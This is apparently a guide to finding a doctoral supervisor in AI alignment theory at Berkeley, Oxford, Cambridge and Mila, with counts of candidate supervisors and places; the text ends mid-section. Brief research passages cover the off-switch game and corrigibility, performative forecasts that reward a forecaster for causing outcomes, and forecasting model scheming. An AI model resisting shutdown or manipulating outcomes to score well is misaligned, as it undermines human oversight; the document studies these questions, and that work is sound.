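# Finding a Supervisor for a Doctoral Thesis in Alignment Theory

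## What a thesis in alignment theory needs from a supervisor

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour match what people intend. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual side of that work, and covers agent foundations, decision theory, and the part of learning theory relevant to alignment. A student writing a doctoral thesis in one of these fields needs a supervisor of record, the university employee formally responsible for the student (North American universities say "advisor"). Few professors both know these fields and hold a post that allows them to supervise, so it helps to know exactly what the student needs from a supervisor and what they can get elsewhere.

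### Three kinds of thesis

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what a goal-directed agent is, including how it reasons about itself and other agents. Textbook models usually place the agent outside its environment, like a player in front of a board. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant asked what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, and is therefore too small to hold a full model of that world. A thesis could address one part of this problem, such as the grounds on which such an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

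Decision theory is the study of what it is rational to choose, given beliefs and preferences. In his Oxford thesis *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), for example, William MacAskill asked what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is true. Where the theories' verdicts are comparable, he argued for choosing the option *a* with the highest value of Σ p(Tᵢ) · CWᵢ(a), where p(Tᵢ) is the person's confidence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(a) is how choiceworthy *a* is if Tᵢ is true. An AI system that is unsure what its users value faces a problem of much the same form.

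Alignment-relevant learning theory consists of proofs about what a learning system will come to do. One example is Vanessa Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda". *Agent Foundations*, a 2024 page from MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors in AI safety, describes the agenda's aim as a mathematical theory of agents that are roughly rational but have limited computing power. A doctoral student working on this could ask what can be proved about an agent whose environment is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. The usual measure is regret, the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, and the theorem is a bound on how fast regret grows.

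Kosoy asked applicants to know theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis, and to have experience proving difficult original theorems. Little of that would help with MacAskill's question, and a moral philosopher could not check the proofs. MATS also listed the agenda under agent foundations, so a field's name is a poor guide to the methods used in it. The student should look for topic match, which is how far a supervisor's own expertise covers the subject of the thesis.

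### The jobs a supervisor does

A supervisor does several jobs, and only some of them, such as taking formal responsibility for the student, require a university post. The University of Oxford requires each faculty or department board to place every research student under "a member of the University or other competent person", and the board remains responsible for the student while the student is on the register. The role carries more power at Berkeley. According to UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), for students in electrical engineering and computer sciences, the advisor decides when the thesis is ready for approval and chairs the dissertation committee, and a student cannot get a degree without a permanent advisor.

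Somebody has to check the proofs, know which lemmas already exist, and notice when a definition is broken, but that person doesn't need a university post. For a MATS placement, Kosoy offered a weekly one-hour group call, replies on a shared Slack workspace usually within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. The University of Oxford Humanities Division's *Code of Practice on Supervision of Graduate Students* (2025), which covers the Faculty of Philosophy, gives the normal minimum as two meetings a term (six a year) and at least one substantive engagement with the student's work, normally a piece of writing. An external mentor (a researcher outside the university who guides the work without a formal appointment) could easily see more of the mathematics than the supervisor of record does. However, Kosoy's weekly hour was for a whole group, and a MATS placement is far shorter than a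 doctorate.

Judging which problems are worth working on is harder to delegate. A student can spend two years on a definition that nobody else uses. The researcher who proposed an agenda knows its open problems best but also has the strongest reason to think them important. MATS, to its credit, put a link to a "mostly critical review" of infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy helped develop for the agenda, next to its link to the agenda. A professor of ordinary learning theory may not be able to settle that dispute, but can tell the student before the examination whether a given theorem would interest anyone who rejects the agenda.

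Funding often comes through the supervisor, at least in North America. In Berkeley's department, the advisor is the first person to ask about financial support, and summer funding generally depends on having an advisor. A nonprofit can give a student a grant, but it cannot hire the student into a university research post.

Rules on examiners differ enough between universities that an outsider who can examine a thesis at one may be barred at another. According to the University of Oxford MPLS Division's *MPLS Division guidance notes on the role of the internal examiner*, one examiner must come from outside the University (MPLS is the science division, which includes computer science). In Oxford's psychology department, the University of Oxford's *Selecting Examiners for DPhil or MSc by Research Vivas* bars the student's own supervisors from examining, and bars anyone with a contractual or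 personal relationship with the student or the supervisors from being the external examiner (DPhil is Oxford's name for the PhD). If philosophy and computer science apply the same test, a mentor whose organisation has paid the student can no longer examine the thesis. This matters in a small field because each such mentor is one fewer possible examiner.

UC Berkeley students can ask for an outsider to join their dissertation committee. On the *EECS Non-Senate Committe Request Form*, they have to explain why nobody on campus could duplicate the outsider's research, attach a CV and confirm that their advisor approves.

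Writing references is the easiest of a supervisor's jobs to share. Anyone who knows the work can write one, though a hiring committee in a philosophy or mathematics department will probably give more weight to a letter from a professor it has heard of.

### Four conditions

The supervisor needs to be eligible to supervise at the university, competent in the methods of the thesis, willing to accept the topic, and able to offer a place in the right year. Lacking any one of these rules out even someone who otherwise looks ideal.

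Kosoy would fail only the eligibility requirement. Kosoy is clearly competent, having created the agenda, and clearly willing, since the MATS page advertised places. But MATS listed Kosoy's affiliations as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, both nonprofits, and neither Oxford nor Berkeley lets someone in that position supervise alone.

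Other supervisors run out of places. In *Graduate Student Positions in Reinforcement Learning at PolyMtl and Mila*, Farahmand (2024) offered one or two places for 2025–26 on the algorithms and theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The places are at Polytechnique Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, whose professors hold posts at partner universities. Even if Farahmand would gladly supervise a thesis on regret bounds for alignment, a third good applicant would not get a place.

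The University of Oxford Humanities Division limits staff with normal teaching and administration to six research students, and those with lighter duties to twelve. University Compare's *History of Art DPhil*, a listing for a degree in the same division, gives three years for full-time study. A supervisor with a limit of six can therefore take at most about two new students a year across all topics, and fewer if students run late. The division expects the standard load to be below the limit.

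It is easy to misjudge a supervisor's competence from their affiliation. In *Information for Prospective Students*, one supervisor at Mila and the Université de Montréal says that they recruit for the university's doctoral programme in linguistics and accept only PhD students they can fund. This supervisor is eligible and has funding when a place opens, but a linguistics programme is the wrong one for a thesis on regret bounds.

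Willingness is the hardest condition to check from outside, so the student has to ask. A decision theorist may know the literature thoroughly and still decline, perhaps because alignment seems a risky choice for a student's career. Staff in Oxford's Humanities Division may tell an enquirer whether they have the time and the specialisation, which are two of the four conditions. They may also discuss the project and suggest other people to approach. An encouraging reply is not an offer of a place, because no individual member of staff there may accept or reject an applicant.

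### Who may supervise

The University of Oxford Humanities Division's *Code of Practice on Supervision of Graduate Research Students* (2023) normally requires a supervisor to be a permanent member of academic staff of "the University". The 2025–26 edition changes this to the "collegiate University", which means the central University together with its colleges, so it seems to bring in academics with permanent college posts. The rules that matter most to a student in a small field are the same in both editions.

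No one may be appointed sole supervisor if they are already known to be leaving their post before the student is due to finish. A researcher with two years left on a contract, for example, cannot supervise a three-year student alone. The rule covers only departures known at the time of appointment, so a professor who accepts a job elsewhere a year later has not broken it. Someone in a substantial externally funded research post may be primary supervisor on a fixed-term contract if the university formally appoints an experienced permanent member of staff as co-supervisor. This route mattered at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research institute that closed in 2024, because its staff worked on fixed-term contracts.

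At least one supervisor must also have enough experience of doctoral supervision in the relevant discipline, at Oxford or elsewhere, and at least one must know how supervision works at Oxford. A first-time supervisor gets an experienced colleague as co-supervisor and mentor. Because alignment theory is a young field, the best match for a topic will often be somebody junior, so a student should probably expect to have a second supervisor with experience of guiding a thesis to completion.

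A supervisor who moves to another university may stay on as co-supervisor if the faculty board approves. A retired supervisor who is still active in research may also continue, alongside a permanent member of staff.

The code has different rules for applicants and admitted students when Oxford lacks a specialist supervisor. The division tells faculties not to admit a candidate if the collegiate University has no suitable specialist supervision. But if an admitted student needs a new supervisor and Oxford has no specialist, the faculty may appoint one from outside, with a permanent Oxford co-supervisor. The faculty may also appoint an outside supervisor at the start, although the division's example is a multidisciplinary project in which Oxford can already supervise some of the disciplines. An applicant in alignment theory therefore does better to present the thesis as decision theory or learning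 theory with one unusual component than as a subject nobody at Oxford works on.

These rules apply to the humanities. A computer science student comes under the University of Oxford MPLS Division's *Code of Practice on the Supervision of Graduate Research Students* (2019). Under that code, students in some subjects typically have a sole supervisor, while those in others have two or more, one of whom is designated as responsible.

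In UC Berkeley EECS, any member of the Academic Senate, the body of regular faculty, can be a student's advisor. The handbook includes assistant professors and does not require them to have had doctoral students before, so a new assistant professor with the right interests can supervise alone at Berkeley but not in Oxford's humanities. Adjunct professors need an exception from the Graduate Division. By special request, the advisor may be a Senate member in another department if EECS lacks the expertise, or an off-campus person "of sufficient distinction" with a Senate member as co-advisor.

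The computer science department at the Université de Montréal asks for a signed form recording the agreement between student and supervisor, and for a supervisor with funding arranged for the whole doctorate, according to a July 2024 copy of its *Admission procedure to the Department of Computer Sc. and Operational Research*. If a professor later has serious reasons to stop supervising, the dean's office can release them and then has one term to take steps towards finding a replacement, according to *Nouveau règlement pédagogique des cycles supérieurs*, a summary of the regulations by the student federation FAÉCUM.

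### When the supervisor has to be found

North American doctorates are longer than British ones. A doctorate in Berkeley's department normally takes five and a half to six years, according to UC Berkeley's *About the Program*, compared with a nominal three at Oxford. Part of the extra time is spent finding an advisor. The department admits students and assigns each a temporary advisor, who helps with courses and the search. Students generally spend two semesters attending group meetings and trying out projects before declaring a permanent advisor. Those who cannot find one by then may not continue in the programme. The permanent advisor needs to stay for another four and a half to five years.

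Oxford does not give students such a year to search. It admits them only if suitable supervision is available, so a student should identify a supervisor, and preferably write to them, before applying.

Although Montréal is in North America, it follows the British timetable, or an even stricter one. Mila grants no degrees, according to its page *PhD research*, and every research student there must have an affiliated professor as supervisor. Mila's *Supervision Requests* describes a form on which applicants can name up to three senior professors. It is open from 15 October to 1 December, for entry the following autumn. Some professors take students only through this form, and others do not use it at all. Selected applicants hear between January and April, and they must apply separately to the professor's university. That deadline can fall very soon after they hear (the computer science department's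 was 1 February in the 2024 copy), so Mila advises applicants to that department to prepare both applications together.

Berkeley's system may be the riskiest for alignment theory, even though it looks the most forgiving. A student can be admitted, move to California and spend a year there before learning that no advisor with a free place wants the topic. The handbook advises students to start looking early, so that it is easier "to retarget your research interests, if necessary". For someone who came to write about embedded agents, retargeting could mean leaving the field, so it is worth writing to possible advisors before applying, even though the department does not ask for it.

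## How many supervisors there are

Nobody appears to have published a count of the professors who could supervise a thesis in alignment theory, but 10 to 30 seems a reasonable guess. Two public lists of AI safety supervisors have 102 names between them. Eight are left after removing people who probably can't supervise and people who don't clearly work on alignment theory. The real number is higher because the lists omit many professors.

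### The two lists

The first list is *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, a table from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It had 59 records in both February and November 2025. One record is a link for sending feedback, so the table lists 58 people.

80,000 Hours sorted the supervisors by area. It put 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), 7 under techniques for enhancing human feedback, 4 under machine learning security, 4 under measuring and forecasting risks, 2 under multi-agent alignment and 17 under "other / across areas". Agent foundations, decision theory and learning theory have no category.

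A student who searched by category would therefore miss most of the relevant people. Judging by the order of the rows, the two people listed under multi-agent alignment are Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who has written on decision theory, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on learning theory, both seem to be under "other". Stuart Russell seems to be under truthful and honest AI, where most people wouldn't look for him.

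The second list is the faculty section of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* page. The Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on risks from AI, suggests that applicants to its fellowships use the page to find a faculty mentor. The section listed 34 faculty in April 2024 and 63 in September 2026, an increase of 85%.

That growth overstates how many new supervisors there are. Professors apply to join, and membership gives them a route to funding for graduate students, so some of the 29 newcomers were established professors who had not applied before. People also seem to stay on the page after they leave. All 34 people listed in April 2024 were still there in September 2026, including Anca Dragan and Samuel Bowman, who have taken jobs at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

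Nineteen people are on both lists, so together the lists name 58 + 63 − 19 = 102 people. There doesn't seem to be a newer general list. *AI safety applying to graduate studies*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, has another list, which it describes as not exhaustive.

### From 102 names to eight

Five of the 102 are easy to remove, which leaves 97. Michael Hippke is a lecturer at an observatory, Michele Neitz is a visiting professor at a law school, and Peter Clark works at the Allen Institute for AI, which is not a university. Dragan and Bowman may still have some students, but an applicant should not count on a place with either.

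The count should also exclude anyone who has no place to offer next year, but neither list has that information, so 97 is an upper limit.

Requiring a supervisor who works on the student's topic rules out far more people. The Future of Life Institute asks its members to describe their research, and seven of the profiles show how this works.

Conitzer is the clearest match. On the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer* page, he says his research directions include decision-theoretic foundations for game theory and self-locating beliefs (what an agent should believe about where it is or which copy it is). He also works on open-source game theory, in which agents can read each other's code before they act. A thesis on how an agent should reason about copies of itself would fit easily with his work.

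Aran Nayebi, also at Carnegie Mellon, proves theorems about the limits of alignment. In his Institute profile, *Aran Nayebi*, he describes a result that even agents with unlimited computing power can't provably align with "all human values" without a large amount of computation. He proposes getting around this by choosing a small set of values, such as corrigibility, which here means keeping humans in control of whether the system stays on.

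Elad Hazan of Princeton is interested in regret minimisation in games as it bears on safety and alignment, according to the Institute's *Elad Hazan*. This is learning theory in the same sense as the regret bounds described earlier. Andrea Lincoln of Boston University writes in *Andrea Lincoln* that she wants approaches to AI safety that give provable guarantees. In *Steve Petersen*, Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, lists formal value learning as an interest.

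The other two profiles are worse matches. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley writes in his profile, *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, about forecasting AI capabilities and building better tools for understanding and aligning AI systems. Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville describes himself in his, *Roman Yampolskiy*, as a safety and security researcher. Either might accept a theoretical thesis, but nothing in their profiles suggests that they would.

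These seven are not a random sample, so five matches out of seven is a much higher rate than the whole list would give. Russell, who is on both lists, works on formal models of an AI system helping a person whose preferences it doesn't know. Adding him and the three theorists from the 80,000 Hours table to the five matches gives nine names.

| Name | University | Closest part of alignment theory | List |
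| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | Decision theory, agent foundations | Both |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Agent foundations | Both |
| Aran Nayebi | Carnegie Mellon | Agent foundations | Future of Life Institute |
| Elad Hazan | Princeton | Learning theory | Future of Life Institute |
| Andrea Lincoln | Boston University | Provable guarantees | Future of Life Institute |
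| Steve Petersen | Niagara | Formal value learning | Future of Life Institute |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois, Urbana-Champaign | Decision theory | 80,000 Hours |
| Daniel Murfet | Melbourne | Learning theory | 80,000 Hours |
| Jan Kulveit | Charles University | Agent foundations | 80,000 Hours |

Niagara doesn't appear to offer a doctorate in philosophy, so Petersen can't be counted, which leaves eight supervisors. Murfet also works with Timaeus, a research nonprofit, so a student should check whether he still takes doctoral students at Melbourne.

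A more generous count would include people like Andreas Krause of ETH Zürich and David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Both have proved well-known results in learning theory, although 80,000 Hours seems to have listed them under truthful AI and risk measurement. The rest of the Future of Life Institute's list probably includes a few more, so a dozen would also be a fair count.

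### Professors the lists miss

A list can easily miss someone like Lincoln. The Boston University faculty page describes her field as average-case fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how much time typical instances of a problem take to solve. It doesn't mention alignment, so a student searching department websites for "AI alignment" wouldn't find her. Yet she sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a funding programme of the UK government's AI Security Institute (Boston University, *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute's Alignment*, 2025). Two other members of that board, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the machine learning researcher Zico Kolter, are on neither supervisor list.

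A better test is to start from students and identify their supervisors. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, and it publishes short biographies of its doctoral fellows. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* together name 22 different supervisors. Only three of the 22 (Conitzer, Russell and Philip Torr) are on either list, and none of those three is among the 2026 cohort's 11 supervisors.

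So the lists are badly incomplete, at least for cooperative AI. But most of the 19 missing people supervise work on subjects such as human-computer interaction, robotics or reinforcement learning, so it doesn't follow that alignment theory has plenty of supervisors. Going by their students' descriptions, perhaps three work on subjects close enough to alignment theory to count: Maria-Florina Balcan at Carnegie Mellon (machine learning theory and game theory), Ariel Procaccia at Harvard (formal models of consensus) and Nika Haghtalab at Berkeley, who supervises a student jointly with Russell. Adding them to the eight makes 11.

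The web pages of centres and departments show a similar pattern. *Our People*, a page for Stanford University's AI safety centre, names three faculty directors. Two of them are on neither list, but both are in aeronautics and astronautics. The University of Edinburgh's *Autonomous and multi agent ML systems* lists David Abel, whose interests are agency, reinforcement learning and the foundations of AI. Those interests are about as close to agent foundations as any on a university web page. However, Abel is an honorary fellow, so a student would have to ask whether he can be the supervisor of record.

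There is also a rough way to estimate how many people both lists miss. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch and tag some, release them, catch a second batch and see how many of those have tags. If the batches are fair samples, then

population ≈ first catch × second catch ÷ number caught twice.

Treating the two lists as the two catches gives 58 × 63 ÷ 19, or about 190 academics in AI safety. For alignment theory, five of the nine names in the table above are on the 80,000 Hours list, six are on the Future of Life Institute's list and two are on both, which gives 5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 15. This second estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is only two people. Three shared names would give 10, and one would give 30.

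The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a professor more likely to be on the other. That is probably false, since both lists favour people who are already prominent in AI safety, and this would make the estimate too low. However, the 15 includes people like Petersen who match the topic but can't take a student. The estimate also leaves out philosophers and mathematicians who know the methods but have never written about AI. A later section discusses whether they can supervise a thesis in alignment theory.

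### How many places that makes

A student needs a free place more than a name. If each supervisor has a steady number of students, a place opens when a student finishes, so supervision capacity (the number of new students a group can take each year) is

new places a year = supervisors × students per supervisor ÷ years per degree.

For example, if 10 supervisors each have four students on five-year degrees, a fifth of the 40 finish each year, which opens 8 places for new students.

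The figures of four students and five years are assumptions. In the table below, both stay fixed and only the number of supervisors changes. The last column assumes that only one student in four writes on alignment theory, which is also a guess.

| Supervisors | Number | New places a year, all topics | If one student in four does alignment theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 10 | 8 | 2 |
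| Left after sorting the lists | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Estimate including people the lists miss | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Upper end of that estimate | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Everyone on the lists who might supervise | 97 | 78 | does not apply |

The share of each supervisor's places that go to alignment theory matters as much as the number of supervisors, and it is harder to find out. Conitzer's lab exists to study the foundations of cooperation between AI agents, so most of his places might suit a student in the field. Hazan is better known for optimisation, and most of his places may go to that.

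Longer degrees reduce the number of places a year. Degrees in Berkeley's computer science department normally take five and a half to six years, and at that length eight supervisors have about 5.6 places a year instead of 6.4. Joint supervision also reduces the number if both supervisors are among those counted, because one student then fills a place with each.

New professors temporarily raise the number, because an assistant professor who arrives with no students may be able to take two or three in the first couple of years, whereas the formula gives 0.8 a year. Recent appointments are therefore worth looking for, and Lincoln, who joined Boston University in 2023, may be one of them.

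### How many students want a place

The best figures on demand come from fellowships, though none is specific to alignment theory. The oldest covers the 2019 class of a fellowship from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for machine learning researchers interested in the long-term effects of AI. The *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported a total of almost 100 applications for doctoral and postdoctoral awards in the Future of Life Institute's first round. The Cooperative AI Foundation has published figures for both of its rounds.

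| Fellowship | Announced | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | Under 5% |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2022 | Almost 100 | 8 doctoral, 1 postdoctoral | About 9% |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | January 2025 | 177 | 16 | 9% |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | February 2026 | 240 | 14 | 6% |

Applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation rose by about 35% in a year, but some of the 240 applicants already had a supervisor. Nine of the 14 fellows chosen in 2026 say they are already doctoral students, and eight of those nine name their supervisors. These students lacked money, or perhaps contacts.

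The other five are more like the readers who need an answer to this question. Matīss Apinis, for example, was a master's student at the University of Latvia who had built tests of how language models reason about Newcomblike problems, in which an agent's choice is correlated with a prediction someone has already made about it. Of the eight professors left after sorting the lists, perhaps two or three work closely enough on decision theory to supervise a thesis on this topic.

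As a rough estimate of demand, suppose a tenth of the 240 applicants wanted to write on alignment theory, and five in 14 of those had no doctoral place yet, the same share as among the fellows. About nine people would then be looking for a supervisor. The eight professors have 6.4 places a year between them. If all of these are open to alignment theory, a good applicant has a decent chance, but if only a quarter are, there are 1.6 places and most of the nine will have to look elsewhere. Real demand is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out everyone who never applied to the Foundation.

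There is less evidence about mentorship outside universities, but the shortage extends there too. In 2024, the MATS agent foundations page listed only one mentor, Vanessa Kosoy. The number of people who applied to work with Kosoy doesn't seem to be public.

### How long it takes to train a new supervisor

Training more students would eventually produce more supervisors. If someone starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 and spends five years on it, two years as a postdoc and one year in a faculty post before taking a first student, that student could start in autumn 2035 and would finish in about 2040.

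A three-year British degree followed directly by a faculty post would shorten the delay, ending it in 2031, but few people manage that. A six-year degree and three postdoctoral years would extend it to 2037. Lincoln finished her doctorate in 2020, spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher and took up her post in 2023. The same three-year gap after a five-year degree would give 2036.

Most doctoral students never become professors. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page shows eight doctoral fellows in the class of 2022, and one of them, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at Toronto. Jin was on the 80,000 Hours list by November 2025, about three years after the award, but the fellowship also accepted people who had already started their doctorates, so the full delay from the start of a doctorate is longer. Others in the class may also become professors, although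 at least one, Johannes Treutlein, has joined Anthropic.

If one graduate in eight becomes a supervisor, eight extra students a year from 2027 would produce one extra supervisor a year from 2035. Each would add 0.8 places a year. Adding ten supervisors would take until 2044, even if nobody retired or left for a company.

Whether that is too slow depends on how soon AI systems can do alignment research themselves. Someone who expects them to do most of it by the early 2030s should give very little weight to a supervisor who appears in 2035. Someone who sees an even chance that human-led theory will still matter then should count about half the benefit. The timing matters less for the student's own thesis, since a doctoral student can publish useful theorems in the second or third year. The Future of Life Institute is not accepting fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses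 the programme's direction, but it doesn't mention automated research as a reason.

Bringing in people who already have posts or are partway through a doctorate is faster than waiting for new hires. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years to Princeton so that two of Hazan's students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, could explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment. If a supervisor learns the new subject alongside such students, the field gains places.

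The UK's AI Security Institute is trying something similar on a larger scale. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the Alignment Project's first grants, with total funding of £27 million. The institute's research agenda includes developing a theory of how models change during training that is good enough to forecast when one is likely to start scheming. The grants may add fewer than 60 new supervisors, since some project leaders may work outside universities or have no free places. But a professor who has just won a grant for alignment theory is interested in the subject and may have money for a student, so the project leaders are worth checking before either of the two lists.

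## Supervision at Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and Mila

Of the eight professors left after sorting the lists, only Stuart Russell works at one of these four places. Oxford is a better option than that suggests, because at least two professors there who are not among the eight have supervised theory theses. Berkeley still seems to have the largest group, although it is smaller than its web page makes it look. Cambridge's best-known alignment supervisor has moved to Montréal.

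### Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at UC Berkeley in 2016, doesn't admit students itself. A student has to join a Berkeley department, usually electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS), and find an advisor there.

Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* of April 2022 lists nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty and roughly 25 PhD students. A September 2026 copy of CHAI's *Our People* lists ten faculty, but four of them work at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, so they can't advise a Berkeley student alone. A fifth, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, is still listed as a Berkeley professor, with a note that she will move to Princeton in July 2018.

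Of the remaining five, only Russell is a good match for alignment theory. Pieter Abbeel works mainly on robotics and deep reinforcement learning, Emma Pierson on inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang on public health and social science. Anca Dragan works on how robots interact with people and also leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

Several entries on the page are years out of date. Pierson's gives autumn 2024 as the time to apply, and Chang's still lists her as a postdoc at Microsoft. A student should check each entry against the professor's own website before relying on it.

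Some of the affiliates are better matches. Nika Haghtalab works on the theory of machine learning and on algorithmic economics, and Mark Bedaywi, a student she co-supervises with Russell, has worked on how to combine several people's preferences fairly. Lijie Chen is an assistant professor in Berkeley's theory group. Nothing in his entry concerns alignment, but he could probably check a proof about agents with limited computing power.

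Jacob Steinhardt is harder to judge, but a theory student should probably not count on him as a supervisor. In his CHAI entry he asks how an agent should decide when its value function is only approximately right, which is a question in decision theory. Nothing in his Future of Life Institute profile is as close to theory. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a speaker page for a conference in Singapore, also lists him as chief executive of Transluce, an AI research organisation.

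Wesley Holliday, who chairs Berkeley's Group in Logic, is an option for a thesis in formal philosophy. He works on logic, probability and voting theory. Niko Kolodny has written on instrumental rationality, meaning what it takes to pursue one's ends sensibly. Lara Buchak was Berkeley's closest match for decision theory, but she left for Princeton after 12 years in the philosophy department. Her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) is about how a person should take risk into account.

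Andrew Critch may be the person at CHAI whose interests are closest to agent foundations. He is a mathematician interested in logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements one hasn't yet proved) and open-source game theory, among other topics. But he is a part-time research scientist and spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI, so he would presumably need a regular faculty member as co-advisor.

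#### What theory students have worked on there

Much of CHAI's theory starts from the assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person whose preferences it doesn't know. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom Russell, Dragan and Abbeel advised and who is now at MIT, studied a simple case called the off-switch game during his doctorate. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or block it. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the robot doesn't know. Acting is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows U and blocks the action whenever U is negative, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

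E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So waiting is never worse than the other two options. For example, if U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. The result is encouraging, but it assumes the person never makes a mistake about U. A doctoral student could work on what happens when people make mistakes, or when the robot assigns zero probability to the truth.

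Michael Dennis came to CHAI from theoretical computer science and was a PhD student there from 2016 to 2023. Russell advised him, according to MATS's *Michael Dennis*. He mainly studied how to choose the environments in which a reinforcement learning agent trains. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers supply an environment with some parameters left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and let an algorithm fill them in.

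How the algorithm should fill them in is a question about choice under ignorance, because nobody knows which environments the agent will meet later. One answer uses regret, measured separately in each environment.

Training then aims to minimize the policy's largest regret across all environments in the family. If that regret is small, the agent does nearly as well as it could in every one of them, including unseen environments that a person designs later. In practice, the training algorithm only approximates this policy, so the guarantee may not hold for the trained network.

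Dennis is now at Google DeepMind and is still interested in foundational problems in decision theory and game theory. His work at Berkeley combined theory with many training runs, which seems typical of CHAI. Someone who wants to write only proofs should ask Russell whether that would be acceptable.

CHAI (2022) announced Johannes Treutlein as one of four new students for that autumn. The Future of Life Institute's *Johannes Treutlein* gives his advisor as Russell and his subject as objective robustness (whether a trained system keeps pursuing the intended goal in new situations) and learned optimisation (whether training can produce a system that is itself an optimiser). He has worked at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, so he was at Berkeley for about two years, though CHAI's people page still listed him as a first-year student in September 2026.

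Treutlein's most theoretical paper from this period is about forecasts that affect what they forecast. Suppose publishing a probability p of a bank run changes the true probability to f(p). An honest forecast has p = f(p). Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters normally get their highest average score by reporting what they believe. Here, a p that makes the outcome easier to predict can score higher than an honest one, so the forecaster has a reason to cause a bank run or prevent one.

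Russell listed that paper in CHAI's *Progress Report* (2023), but he isn't one of its authors. It followed up on work that Treutlein had done at MATS under Evan Hubinger, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so Treutlein seems to have brought the problem with him. This suggests that Russell lets students pursue their own theory projects, which is good for those who already have one, but much of the guidance may have to come from other people.

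#### How many places Russell has

CHAI's people page lists 20 PhD students, but at least two of them, Treutlein and Hanlin Zhu, have left. Russell advised Zhu together with Jiantao Jiao, and the Berkeley AI Research lab's showcase of graduating students (BAIR, 2026) lists Zhu's next job as one at OpenAI. Seven of the remaining 18 started in 2019 or 2020, so most of those seven have probably finished or are about to. CHAI therefore probably has between 11 and 18 PhD students, compared with roughly 25 in 2022.

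The table below counts the 20 students by the year they started. The numbers in the last column are minimums, because CHAI names no advisor for six of them (three who started in 2020, one in 2023 and two in 2024).

| Started in autumn | PhD students listed | Known to have Russell as an advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 5 | 2 |
| 2021 | 3 | 3 |
| 2022 | 4 | 3 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
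| 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 |

Russell took at least three students in each of 2021 and 2022, and then between one and three a year. The earlier counts omit students who have graduated, so the real decline may be steeper. For entry in autumn 2027, one or two places across all his topics seems a reasonable guess. He shares five of his 13 known students with another Berkeley professor, which may let him take more.

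Some recent students do lean towards theory. Bhaskar Mishra, who started in 2023, works on the theory of reinforcement learning, and Karim Abdel Sadek, who started in 2025, describes his style as a mix of theory and practice. Zhu's interests seem to have shifted while he was there. CHAI lists them as machine learning theory, especially reinforcement learning theory, but *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses, gives his dissertation's title as *Towards Understanding and Improving Large Language Model Reasoning*. The dissertation may still contain plenty of theory.

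As of November 2025, CHAI's *Work With Us* tells prospective students to apply directly to the relevant Berkeley programme. They can mention CHAI in the application, but CHAI can't review it or give feedback, and will discuss supervision only after Berkeley has admitted them. A general enquiry to the centre is therefore unlikely to settle anything, and an email to one professor about a specific theorem has a better chance.

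CHAI also has postdocs who may advise junior researchers. One of them, Ben Plaut, works partly on the theory of how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. A postdoc can't be the advisor of record, but may have more time than Russell to go through a proof.

### Oxford

Oxford's recent alignment theory theses come from more than one department. The supervisors who can be identified work on verification, game theory or causal statistics, and the students seem to have contributed most of the ideas about alignment themselves.

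#### Computer science

The clearest example is Joar Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies when one can infer what an agent wants from how it behaves. Alessandro Abate of the computer science department supervised it, and the Future of Humanity Institute funded it.

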